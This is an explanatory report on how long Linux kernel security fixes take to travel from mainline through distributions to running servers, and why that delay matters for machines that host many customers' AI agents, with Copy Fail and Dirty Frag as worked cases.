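# Patch delays and AI-built exploits on machines that host AI agents

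## What happens between the publication of a fix and a machine that runs it?

When developers repair a security flaw, they publish the fix, and the people who run the affected machines install it days or even many months later. In the meantime, anyone can study the fix and work out which flaw it repairs. Building an attack used to take an expert weeks, which gave operators time to install the fix, but AI models have now removed much of that time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model from the AI company Anthropic started from a published patch and wrote its first working attack on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in just under an hour. The delay matters most for kernels and hypervisors, because they isolate strangers who share a computer from one another.

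### What kernels and hypervisors keep apart

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs and users separate from one another. A program can open a file or send data only through the kernel, which checks whether the program has permission. Linux, the kernel on most cloud servers, puts its file systems, network code and device drivers into one large program with full power over the machine. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch-to-PoC* that a single bug anywhere in the kernel can therefore compromise the whole system.

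A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. The common hypervisors are KVM, Xen, VMware ESXi and Hyper-V, and cloud companies use them to rent out parts of one server to different customers. A container uses fewer resources than a virtual machine. It is an isolated group of programs that shares the host's kernel with everything else on the machine. A microVM, such as those made by Firecracker, is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel.

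An intruder who gets into one customer's account on a server with fifty customers can use a kernel flaw to reach the other forty-nine customers' data. On a laptop with one user, the same flaw gives the intruder more control, but mostly over data belonging to that user.

Attackers can take control of a machine in two ways. In a local privilege escalation, someone who can already run ordinary programs on a machine gains full control of it ("root", in Linux terms). In a guest-to-host escape, someone inside a virtual machine takes over the physical machine beneath it. Copy Fail, a flaw that the security firm Theori disclosed in April 2026, allowed local privilege escalation on nearly every version of Linux in ordinary use since 2017. Containers gave no protection because they share the host's kernel. The Record's *Dirty Frag* describes how a compromised program could break out of its container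 and control the entire server. An attacker in a virtual machine would have gained control of only that virtual machine. E2B, a company that runs each customer's AI agent in its own Firecracker microVM, points out that reaching its hosts would take a Firecracker escape as well as the kernel bug. E2B has a commercial interest in this claim, but the kernel developers also state in their notes that the flaw does not cross the boundary of a virtual machine.

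### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A zero-day is a flaw with no public fix yet. Once a fix is public but some machines still lack it, the flaw is an N-day. Zero-days get more attention, but Xiao and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. They consider N-days more dangerous in some ways because the patch is a "roadmap" to the bug.

Comparing a program before and after a fix shows where the developers changed it, and the change is usually small. This is easy with Linux because its source code is public. With Windows, outsiders can compare only the compiled programs, which are harder to read but still show what changed. Linux developers also attach labels to many fixes. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of these labels names the earlier change that introduced the bug. The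 label is public, and maintainers need it to tell which versions require the fix.

Someone who knows where a flaw is still has to work out how to attack it. The next step is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw, often with no result except a crash. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Defenders also want proofs of concept, which help them find out which versions are vulnerable and which repairs are urgent. In practice, people mix up the two terms, so a headline about a "public PoC" can mean either one. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, a notice to the university's staff, uses "proof-of-concept" for a program that reliably took control of machines, which is an exploit by any strict definition.

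### The stages of a Linux fix

Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developers responsible for that part of the Linux kernel, usually copying the kernel's security team, and they develop a fix together. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the reporter or an affected company can then ask the developers to withhold the finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo, and the only accepted reason for it is the logistics of testing and large rollouts.

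AI has already changed this stage. A reporter who found a bug with AI assistance must now treat it as public, because the security team keeps seeing several researchers find the same bug this way, often on the same day. The reporter should still withhold the program that triggers the bug. Tarreau (2026) proposed this rule in documentation changes that the maintainer accepted in May. Before that, in March, Theori had privately reported Copy Fail, which it found with its own AI tool after about an hour of scanning.

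**Mainline and stable releases.** The fix goes first into the mainline kernel, the main development version, which ordinary users are not supposed to run. Other maintainers then copy it into the stable kernels, older versions that receive repairs but no new features. According to Li and colleagues, most stable versions last two or three months, while some "long-term" ones have lasted six years, and a new release of each comes out every week or two. The older the version, the more its code may differ from mainline. When the code differs, somebody has to adapt the fix, and the adapted fix is called a backport.

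**Distribution package.** Most operators install a kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which starts from a stable or long-term version and adds its own changes. Some distributions adopt fixes from the stable version in batches, but may take a single urgent fix directly from mainline. Either way, they have to prepare and test a package. Pu and colleagues note that a fix often takes dozens of days to reach this stage.

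**Image, rollout and reboot.** The remaining steps are up to the operator. A company with a large fleet of machines usually builds the new kernel into an image, the standard copy of the system from which its machines start. It tries the image on a few machines, then extends it to the others in steps so that a faulty update can't take them all down at once. For comparison, an update sent through Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically reaches 90% of enrolled devices in seven days, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider that pace probably on the fast side.

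The restart is easy to overlook, but the old kernel stays in memory until the machine restarts, so a machine can keep running the flawed kernel for weeks with the repaired one on its disk. On a shared machine, a restart also interrupts every customer's work unless the operator moves that work elsewhere first. Operators who cannot restart at once may be able to use a mitigation, a measure that blocks the use of a flaw before the fix is installed. For Copy Fail, they could switch off the affected part of the kernel, which most systems did not need.

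### When outsiders can first read the flaw

Outsiders can read a fix as soon as it enters mainline, and often earlier, because kernel developers discuss patches on public mailing lists and collect them in public copies of the source code before sending them to mainline.

An exploit for Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that came to light a week after Copy Fail, was public before several distributions had patches. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered the flaws, reported them privately on 29 and 30 April 2026 and, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, submitted patches to the public kernel networking list. Kim planned to disclose the flaws on 12 May. A fix for one of them appeared in the networking developers' public source code, and a security specialist publicly remarked that it resembled Copy Fail. A pseudonymous researcher, SiCk, read the change, built an exploit from it and published the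 exploit on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) denies having had contact with the people keeping the embargo or having known the planned date. Kim had sent the details to the distributions' private mailing list only on 7 May. By 8 May, The Record reported, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had released patches, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still preparing theirs.

So a flaw can count as an N-day, meaning that a fix is public somewhere, while many operators have nothing to install. The owner of an exposed machine has therefore not necessarily been careless.

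Official warnings come after the fix by design. Each publicly listed flaw gets an identifier in a CVE record (Copy Fail's is CVE-2026-31431). Under the policy in the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's developers assign these identifiers automatically only once a fix is in a stable kernel. The kernel's security team doesn't send out warnings either. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel maintainer, wrote in a public discussion of Copy Fail that the team's job ends when the fix reaches mainline: "We do not do 'announcements' of anything to anyone".

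Kernel developers give a CVE record to every bug fix that looks as if it might matter and advise users to install all of these fixes, because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable and developers often cannot tell when they fix it. As a result, users can learn little from the records about which fixes are urgent. Solar Designer (2026), writing on the public security list oss-security, counted 168 kernel CVE records that received a severity score on 25 April, four days before Copy Fail became news. The scores ran from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail had 7.8. Solar Designer seems right that nobody could have picked this record out from the others, although Kroah-Hartman found it confusing that people had ignored the score.

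### Two intervals and the gap between them

Patch latency is the time between a fix being published and a given machine running it. The patch gap is the period when a fix is public but some machines still lack it. Copy Fail shows how the gap opens. The dates below come from UCLA. Solar Designer looked up the severity score, and Chapman (2026) described the state of the stable kernels on oss-security on the day of disclosure.

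| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the mainline fix |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw privately | −9 |
| 1 April | The fix enters mainline | 0 |
| 11 April | Two recent stable kernels include it | 10 |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE record | 21 |
| 25 April | The record gets a severity score | 24 |
| 29 April | Theori discloses the flaw; five older long-term kernels still lack the fix | 28 |
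| By 30 April | A working exploit is public | 29 at most |

The fix was public for four weeks before most people heard of the flaw. An operator running one of the five older kernels who installed every stable release on the day it came out would still have been exposed on 29 April.

Suppose a fix is published on 1 April, a distribution ships its package on 5 May, and an operator restarts the last machine on 19 May. That machine's patch latency is 48 days, of which the operator caused 14. Counting from the package's release instead would give 14 days for the same machine, so it is worth checking which date a published figure starts from.

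The other interval, time to exploit, runs to the first observed attack. Some sources count from the disclosure of the flaw and others from the release of the patch. If the first observed attack on Copy Fail had been on 30 April, its time to exploit would have been one day from disclosure and 29 days from the patch. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread across Windows machines in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. The end point is also uncertain because attacks can go unnoticed. One common reference is the KEV catalogue, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities it knows attackers have used.

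If a machine's patch latency is longer than the time to exploit, the machine is exposed to an existing attack for the difference. The time to exploit a flaw is the same for the whole fleet, but patch latency varies by machine, and an average can hide the slow ones.

### Why "local" means something else on an agent host

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, often by running commands and writing code. An agent host is a machine that runs these agents, often for many customers at once.

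On an ordinary company server, an intruder has to get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a website, before using a local privilege escalation flaw in the kernel to take over the machine. Operators therefore have some reason to patch such flaws after those that attackers can use from the internet. On an agent host, an attacker doesn't need to break in first, because the machine is meant to run customers' code. Copy Fail required an ordinary account and no action by a victim, and a customer of an agent service may have equivalent access within minutes of signing up.

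Theori drew the same distinction in its advice to operators on who should patch first. Its disclosure page, Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, puts services that run customers' code, including agent sandboxes, in the "High" group because "tenant becomes host root". It puts servers where only one company's staff can run commands in the "Medium" group. An analyst at the security company Bugcrowd, cited by InfoQ (2026), likewise listed sandboxes that run model-written commands inside containers among the three most exposed kinds of system. Both judgements concern machines where customers share a kernel. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, the same flaw gives an attacker control of only that customer's virtual machine, and the attacker needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach anyone else.

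## How long do Linux fixes take to reach the kernels that operators install?

A company that runs an agent host usually has to wait for its Linux distribution to copy a kernel fix from mainline and publish a package. Li and colleagues made the broadest measurement of the copying step. Amazon Linux, one of the quicker distributions, copied about four in five fixes from mainline within 100 days. SUSE took more than 300 days for one fix in five. These figures include fixes for ordinary bugs as well as security fixes, and distributions hurry fixes for bugs they know are dangerous.

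### Delays by distribution

The researchers tracked 584,000 changes through the public source code of eight distributions and of the long-term kernels that most of them build on. They covered 21 branches, or separately maintained versions: four each from Ubuntu and Oracle, three each from SUSE, Amazon Linux 2 and Android, two from Debian, and one each from Fedora and Arch. Red Hat is missing, mostly because it lacks public source repositories.

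The researchers counted the days between each fix's appearance in mainline and its appearance in the distribution's branch, which required matching every copy with its original. This was easy in the long-term kernels, where 99.3% of changes include a reference to the mainline change they came from. It was harder in distributions, because some merge a large batch of fixes at once. The researchers then had to work out the batch's contents from its title or, for Ubuntu, from the public bug tracker.

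| Distribution | Delay from mainline | Delay from the long-term or stable kernel it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Arch, Fedora | Almost all fixes within 100 days | Not given |
| Amazon Linux 2 | About 20% took 100 days or more | All within 25 days |
| Android | About 20% took 100 days or more | 78% within one day, the rest much later |
| Ubuntu | Between Amazon and SUSE | On version 18.04, 20% took more than 150 days |
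| Oracle | Between Amazon and SUSE | About 20% took more than 100 days |
| Debian | Between Amazon and SUSE | Not given |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise | About 20% took more than 300 days | All within 25 days |

SUSE's two figures can both be true because it follows a stable kernel only for the two or three months that the kernel is maintained, then picks each fix from mainline individually. At every distribution except Debian, 40% to 70% of the fixes picked this way took more than 100 days. But SUSE also takes more fixes than any other distribution, about 35 a day on its version of kernel 5.3, when the comparable long-term kernel took about 20. The average delay includes fixes that arrive after a year but leaves out fixes that a distribution never takes, so SUSE's thoroughness makes its average worse.

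By contrast, Debian took about 17 fixes a day into its version of kernel 5.10, compared with 25 in the long-term kernel it follows, because it copies only fixes for the parts of the kernel it enables. Li and colleagues consider this risky because anyone who enables another part gets outdated code.

Fedora and Arch avoid the longest delays by moving to a new kernel version every two or three months, but they also get every bug newly introduced into mainline. The distributions that stay on one version for years took in only about 2% to 18% of those bugs, depending on the branch. Li and colleagues suspect that the choice is economic, because Fedora and Arch are community projects with few resources for maintaining an old version, while commercial distributions have customers who need stability.

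All these counts stop when a fix appears in the distribution's source code, before packaging, rollout and restart, so they are a lower limit on patch latency. A company could use the fastest distribution in the table and still run an old kernel.

But the table probably overstates the wait for a flaw that everyone recognises as dangerous. Distributions often take fixes with a CVE record straight from mainline. On average, these fixes reached the distributions 74 days before they reached the long-term kernels, and those that reached the distributions later were only 17 days behind. The ordinary delays are a better guide to a flaw like Copy Fail, whose fix attracted little attention until Theori disclosed what it repaired.

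### Where the days go

Maintainers of the long-term kernels look through a few hundred mainline changes a day and decide which ones each kernel needs. The fixes they copied in mainline order all arrived within 80 days. About 30% of all fixes arrived after fixes that had entered mainline later, which suggests that the maintainers had at first skipped them. Half of those skipped fixes took more than 100 days.

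The late fixes were less likely to have a label. In kernel 5.15, 81% of the fixes that arrived in order had a label that identified the change responsible for the bug or flagged the fix for the maintainers to consider for the stable kernels, compared with 26% of the late fixes. The late fixes were also larger, which makes them harder to fit into old code. 29% of them were longer than about 75 lines, compared with 9% of the others. Labels may not explain all of the difference in timing, because authors probably take more care to label the fixes that they think matter. Still, adding a label takes an author little time compared with the months that a fix can be delayed if a maintainer overlooks it.

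Other fixes never reach the long-term kernels. Distributions had picked many fixes that the long-term kernels lacked. Where such a fix had a label naming the origin of the bug, the researchers could check whether the long-term kernel contained the same bug. It did in 21% to 35% of these cases, depending on the branch. A distribution that relied only on the long-term kernel would have missed those fixes.

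Much of the delay at Ubuntu and Oracle came at the next step, when they copied batches of fixes from the long-term kernels. Ubuntu 18.04 once went 144 days without taking a batch, and Oracle's longest pause was 233 days. Ubuntu's maintainers told the researchers that the company had been busy with other important work. During the pauses, they picked fixes with CVE records at about three times the usual rate, 1.7 a day instead of 0.58, so customers got those fixes but waited months for the rest.

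Having many kernel versions in service adds to the work of delivering fixes. According to Ubuntu Server Gazette's *The unbelievable number of supported kernels in Ubuntu*, Ubuntu chooses a kernel version for each release and then backports fixes to it for longer than the kernel project maintains that version. Engineers may have to adapt the same fix separately for each old version, and they can make mistakes. Red Hat's notice *RHSA 2026:41236* (2026) announces several security fixes for an edition of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, which first came out in 2014, and a correction to an earlier backport that was missing its last line.

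### Do newer kernels get fixes sooner?

Kernel developers have long advised operators to run the latest stable or long-term kernel, and Li and colleagues' data offer some support. In the three newest long-term kernels they studied, about 5% of fixes took more than 100 days to arrive, compared with 15% to 25% in the older ones. But the newer kernels also did better when the researchers compared only the first year of each kernel's life, so part of the difference may be due to maintainers improving over time.

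*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer set of flaws. It traces fixes for 6,464 CVEs that the Linux project had issued since February 2024, when it began to assign its own, through six long-term kernels, from 5.4 to 6.12. Each flaw counts once for every kernel that needed a fix, because each kernel means separate work for the maintainers. This gives 32,857 cases with known dates.

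They analysed these cases with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that estimates how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here a flaw "survives" until developers fix it. The clock starts on the day when somebody added the faulty code and stops when the fix enters the long-term kernel in question. If S(t) is the share of flaws still open after t days, the researchers estimate it as

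S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all days up to t on which fixes arrived,

where n is the number of flaws open just before that day and d is the number that developers fixed on it. Suppose there are 100 open flaws, and developers fix 10 on day 30 and another 9 on day 60. Then S(60) = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 9/90) = 0.81. The median survival time is the day when S falls to one half.

Across all cases, the median was 1,976 days, or about 5.4 years. It rose steadily with the age of the kernel, from 1,112 days in version 6.12 to 2,677 days in version 5.4.

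Most of the five years must have passed before anyone knew about the flaw, so the figure is not a measure of how long fixes take. Przymus and colleagues write that developers typically get a fix for a confirmed security flaw into the kernel within hours or days, and the delays that Li and colleagues measured after that point are mostly weeks or months.

The contrast between old and new kernels is also weaker evidence than it looks. Linux 5.4 came out in November 2019. Apart from bugs introduced by later backports, it can contain only flaws older than that, so a flaw found in it in 2025 was at least five years old however quickly the fix arrived. Linux 6.12 came out in November 2024 and also contains younger flaws, which lower its median. Some, and perhaps most, of the gap would exist even if every kernel received every fix on the same day. The comparison is also biased in the other direction,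 because the researchers left out cases where either date was missing, so a flaw that was never fixed in 5.4 does not count against that kernel.

Przymus and colleagues call the effect modest. They measure it with Somers' D, which is the share of pairs of cases in which the newer kernel had the shorter time, minus the share in which it had the longer one. The value was 0.13, which means that the newer kernel had the shorter time in about 56 or 57 pairs out of 100. The advice to run a recent kernel is probably still right, but Copy Fail is more direct evidence for it, because five older kernels lacked the fix when it was disclosed.

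### Severity scores and the flood of records

In the same data, a flaw's severity was almost unrelated to how long it survived (Somers' D = −0.01). Flaws scored "critical" had a longer median survival than those scored "low" (2,115 days against 1,562), although each group had barely more than 100 cases.

One reason is that the scores are based on nearly identical descriptions. More than 95% of the scored records describe a flaw that someone with an ordinary account on the machine can exploit easily, without any action by a victim. The kernel developers assign no severity because the same kernel runs in refrigerators and data centres, and the danger depends on the use. Outside bodies, such as the US National Vulnerability Database, add the scores later.

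A CVE record comes after the fix, so its score cannot have sped up the first repair. At most, it could have influenced the backports to other kernels. The finding also doesn't extend to distributions, some of which sort fixes by urgency under their own rules.

Under the rules on Ubuntu's wiki, fixes of medium or lower priority go through the regular update cycle, while high or critical ones often require an emergency kernel. Canonical (2026), the company behind Ubuntu, scheduled one regular cycle to start on 22 June and the next on 3 August, with the release in the week of 31 August. A medium-priority fix that just missed the June cycle would have reached users ten weeks later, which is a long time to leave an agent host exposed to a local flaw whose severity was underestimated.

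Rating each fix has also become much harder. Between 2006 and 2018, about 84 CVE records a year concerned the Linux kernel. Since February 2024, the project has published about 14 a day, roughly sixty times as many. Three or four senior developers examine every change to a stable kernel and vote on whether it needs a record, and Przymus and colleagues doubt that this can last. The 74-day head start that Li and colleagues found for fixes with CVE records dates mostly from before the increase, when a record was a rarer and stronger signal. It may have shrunk since then.

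Diagnosing a flaw and coordinating its repair across branches is usually harder than writing the fix. Three quarters of the fixes that Przymus and colleagues examined added no more than nine lines, and most touched a single file. Kees Cook, a kernel developer whom they quote, thinks that operators who want to run "a kernel with the flaws fixed" have to either install the latest stable kernels or assess every fix against the threats they face.

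### Canonical's move to weekly releases

Canonical announced a faster schedule for Ubuntu's kernels in September 2026. Its *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* gives the growth of "AI-driven CVEs" as the reason. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs, Canonical Changes to a Two-Week Stable* (2026), the company also blames the kernel project's practice of giving CVE records to thousands of bugs.

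Canonical used to update Ubuntu kernels on a three-week cycle, but it often had to extend the cycle because of urgent flaws, customer requests and faulty updates, according to its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement*. It replaced that cycle with a four-week one for regular updates and added two-week cycles for serious security fixes. This schedule was still in force when Copy Fail became public. According to Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026), the company responded by bringing a security cycle forward to 3 May 2026, four days after the disclosure and 32 days after the fix had entered mainline.

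The new schedule merges the regular and security cycles into a single two-week cycle. *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. Fixes accumulate until a cut-off date. In the first week, Canonical builds the kernels, checks that they start and run, and puts them in a public area for release candidates. It spends the second week testing them on certified hardware, then releases them. A new cycle starts every week, so engineers prepare one kernel while the previous one is in its final tests. Canonical has not cut the full testing process to seven days, as *Ubuntu Kernels Move to Weekly Releases for Faster CVE Fixes* (Linuxiac, 2026) points out.

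On this timetable, a fix that is ready just before the cut-off reaches users in two weeks, and one that just misses it takes three. This is a large improvement for medium-priority fixes, which could take ten weeks in the summer. The gain is smaller for the most serious flaws, because Canonical already made exceptions for them.

Operators who want a fix within a week can install the release candidate before Canonical has finished testing it. Pogorelec warns that they must then deal with any new faults in it themselves. On a shared machine, a fault would also affect every customer. A more cautious operator could use the extra week to test the candidate on a few machines, then start the wider rollout on the day of the release.

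Canonical also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's public disclosure, or general advice on hardening the system if no safe workaround exists. This would help with a flaw like Copy Fail, which had a simple workaround. But the fix for Copy Fail had already been public for four weeks when the flaw was disclosed.

More frequent releases shorten only the last stage of a fix's path to operators. They do little for a fix that the long-term maintainers have passed over or that nobody has yet adapted to an old kernel. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still lacked fixes for a flaw in the kernel's network code, which Anthropic had already used to gain full control of servers that had a particular network feature.

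## How long do servers in use run with a known kernel flaw?

After a distribution releases a repaired kernel, operators still have to install it. The broadest recent figures on how long this takes come from the telecommunications company Verizon and cover software of every kind. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in the KEV catalogue, up from 32 the year before. They fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Operators probably take longer to patch kernels than most programs, because a kernel patch normally takes effect only after a restart.

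### What Verizon's figures count

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Its patching figures come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this edition is the first in the report's 19 years in which attackers got in more often through software flaws than with stolen passwords and other credentials.

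Organisations have more reason to quickly patch flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue than other flaws, because attackers already use them. The catalogue includes flaws in kernels, archive programs, firewalls and backup software. A company that patches its laptops quickly and its servers slowly contributes both delays to the same median.

Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanners. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations at greater length. Each record is one flaw on one machine. Qualys used survival analysis, the method that Przymus and colleagues applied to the Linux source code, but counted from the day CISA listed the flaw.

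| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, year to October 2024 | Still open, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The last rows are less certain than the first because Qualys could not follow flaws listed late in the year for as long. Qualys says this may make the long-term figures look slightly better than they are.

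Qualys also gives a median of only 9 days from the detection of a flaw to its repair, compared with Verizon's 43, but the two companies measure different things. Qualys counts each machine separately and leaves out those that nobody fixed. Verizon measures the time until a flaw is "fully patched", which presumably means on every affected machine in the organisation. If a company finds a flaw on 100 machines, repairs 60 of them within 9 days and reaches the last one on day 43, its median repair time per machine is at most 9 days, but the flaw remains in its fleet for 43. The longer figure matters more to a company that runs agents for many customers, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

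Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that the figures got worse because defenders had more to do, though they kept up their pace. The median stayed at 9 days while the number of records rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells.

The counts clearly show that the workload grew, but the steady median is weak evidence that organisations closed cases as fast as before. The median covers only closed cases, and the share of cases closed fell from 96.4% to 91.1%. If organisations had put off the difficult machines, the median would have looked just as good. In total, 47 million cases remained open, and organisations were closing very few of the oldest. The open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364.

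Some organisations fix flaws much faster than the average. In the latest year, they had fixed 12% of the cases before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, so they cannot have been relying on the listing to decide what was urgent.

### Servers had a long tail ten years ago

The slow last part of the curve also appears in older data. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) followed 112 server programs at 28,000 enterprises, using internet scans from October 2015 to November 2017. Many server programs announce their name and version to anyone who connects. The study compared these announcements with a public list of vulnerable versions and recorded when each server first appeared with a newer version.

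On average, the enterprises took 56 days to patch half of the vulnerable servers and 282 days to patch 90% of them. These times exclude the 1.5 million of the 17.9 million vulnerable servers that were never patched during the study.

| Software | Days to patch half | Days to patch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH (remote login) | 22 | 317 |
| Apache (web server) | 24 | 323 |
| Microsoft IIS (web server) | 32 | 552 |
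| Average of 112 server programs | 56 | 282 |
| Chrome (browser on staff computers) | 18 | 78 |
| Average of 12 programs on staff computers | 67 | 200 |

The median OpenSSH server got its patch almost as soon as the median Chrome browser, but the slowest tenth of servers took more than ten months. Kotzias and colleagues suggest that servers fall behind because their programs don't update automatically. Among enterprises with at least 1,000 machines, the ten quickest patched 90% of their staff computers in under ten days, while the slowest took 500 days on average.

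The server figures are probably somewhat too high. Distributions that backport a fix often keep the program's old version number, so some servers that looked vulnerable from outside already had the fix. The data are also about ten years old. But Qualys found a similar gap between staff computers and servers in its recent records. For the 52 flaws it examined individually, the median repair time on staff computers was consistently under 14 days. On servers and network equipment it was often months, including 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software and 232 days for one in Cisco's network device software.

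### Why the figures for kernels are harder to get

Verizon's headline figures do not separate kernels from other software. Qualys's 52 flaws include one in the Linux kernel, known as Dirty Pipe, and at least two in the Windows kernel, but Qualys gives no curve for kernels as a group. Kotzias and colleagues could not have used their method on kernels, because servers don't normally expose their kernel version to outsiders.

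A scanner installed on the machine can read the kernel version, but if it checks only the list of installed packages, it will count a machine as fixed when the repaired kernel is on the disk and the old one is still in memory. A scanner that relies on version numbers can report a machine as vulnerable when its older kernel version contains a backported fix. Either kind may still flag a machine that is no longer exposed because an operator has switched off the vulnerable part of the kernel.

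The choice of starting date matters even more. CISA had listed Copy Fail in the KEV catalogue by early May 2026, about a month after the fix entered mainline. If an operator restarted the last machine ten days after the listing, the delay would be ten days in Qualys's analysis, but the machine's patch latency, counted from mainline, would be about six weeks.

So 43 days is a poor estimate of how long kernels stay unpatched. It may be too long for companies that restart their servers every month, but it is probably too short for the rest, because a kernel is harder to patch in practice than almost any other program.

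### Why kernels wait longer than other software

An administrator can usually update a web server program and restart it in a few seconds, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. A new kernel requires a restart of the whole machine. If the new kernel has a serious fault, the machine may not start again, and someone has to repair it in person or through a separate management connection.

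This risk is one reason companies roll out new kernels in stages. Qualys blames slow server repairs on manual updates, limits on downtime and "change windows", the hours in which a company allows such work. It found that organisations repaired only about 40% of cases in the first week after detection, a share that hardly changed in four years.

Suppose an operator has 2,800 servers and needs four hours to move the work off one of them, restart it and check it. If the operator restarts 100 a day, about 17 servers are out of service at any moment and the whole fleet takes four weeks, so the average server waits two weeks for the new kernel. Finishing in two days would mean restarting 1,400 a day, with about 233 out of service at a time. Few companies keep that much spare capacity, since they would have to pay for it all year.

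Long jobs make it harder to restart a server. A calculation that has been running for ten days may lose its results unless the program saves its progress. An agent in the middle of a task may have files open and commands running. Operators can often move a virtual machine to another server without stopping it, but containers are harder to move this way. Many operators stop sending new work to the server and wait for the old work to finish, which can take days if customers' jobs have no time limit.

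Drivers also delay kernel updates. Some manufacturers supply the drivers for their network cards or AI chips separately from the kernel, and each driver has to work with the exact kernel that the server runs. If a driver fails to load after an update, the server will start normally but may be unable to do the work it was bought for. Operators of these servers have to test the kernel and driver together, and sometimes wait for the manufacturer.

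### Copy Fail before its disclosure

When Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026, most distributions still had no patched kernel, even though the kernel's security team had known since March how serious the flaw was. James (2026), a Gentoo developer, quotes Brian Pak, one of the flaw's discoverers, in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* as saying that the discoverers gave the team "a fully working exploit" with their report on 23 March. Pak added that they had since learned that such details don't automatically reach the distributions.

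James points to a 27 March message on a public kernel mailing list that mentioned what the flaw exposed, five days before the fix. But the severity score of 25 April came with a misleading explanation, which described damage to encrypted data and possible crashes but left out that an attacker could reliably take control of the machine. James asked how the explanation could be accurate when the developers had already seen the exploit.

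In *CVE-2026-31431*, Kroah-Hartman, who signs messages on the oss-security list as Greg KH (2026), argued that paying customers should ask their distribution why it missed a flaw that had a published score. In a later message that James quotes, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the people who handle CVE records cannot know when somebody is about to release an exploit, because nobody has to tell them.

Theori could have warned the distributions itself. Their private mailing list allows a finder to write to it once the kernel's security team has a fix, so Theori would have had four weeks to do so. Solar Designer (2026), in the same discussion as Kroah-Hartman, thinks the decision not to notify the distributions was partly the researchers' but doesn't blame them, because the two groups' instructions make notifying difficult.

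Qualys had reached a similar view in March after reporting another Linux flaw. The distributions had reviewed and tested the patches and prepared their updates in advance, which Qualys called "clearly beneficial". But it decided to deal only with the kernel's security team from then on, because the two groups' policies differed so much. Solar Designer proposed that the security team itself warn the distributions about the few flaws it knows will attract attention, about a week before disclosure and never more than 14 days before.

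A warning would probably have saved a good deal of time. The fix needed changes to work on the older kernels. James tried to adapt it, found that other parts of the code had changed too, and was not confident enough in the result to release it. But on the morning of 30 April, about 15 hours after the disclosure, Greg KH wrote that backports were on their way and that new kernel releases with them would follow in an hour or so. Some of this work may have started before the disclosure, but the five older long-term kernels had gone four weeks without a fix that the developers could finish in less than a day once the disclosure had drawn attention to the flaw.

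### When each distribution had a fixed kernel

Theori's disclosure came with a working exploit, so from 29 April anyone with an account on an unprotected machine could try it. UCLA told its staff on 30 April that a security company had already reported attacks.

On the same day, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, warned that no distribution had released a fixed kernel package. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) listed Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and SUSE as having no fix and Red Hat's status as unknown. The warning was slightly too broad. Security specialist wdormann had noted on Mastodon that Fedora 42 and later already had updated kernels, although Fedora had published no notice about the flaw. Fedora moves quickly to new kernel versions, so its users may have received the fix without anyone at Fedora knowing what it was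 for.

Ubuntu's first response, announced on 30 April in the security notice *USN-8226-1* (2026), was to update the package that loads optional parts of the kernel so that it would no longer load the vulnerable one. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, reported that the flaw affected every Ubuntu release before 26.04. Canonical brought a security cycle forward to 3 May and planned to release repaired kernels from it as soon as it had built and tested them.

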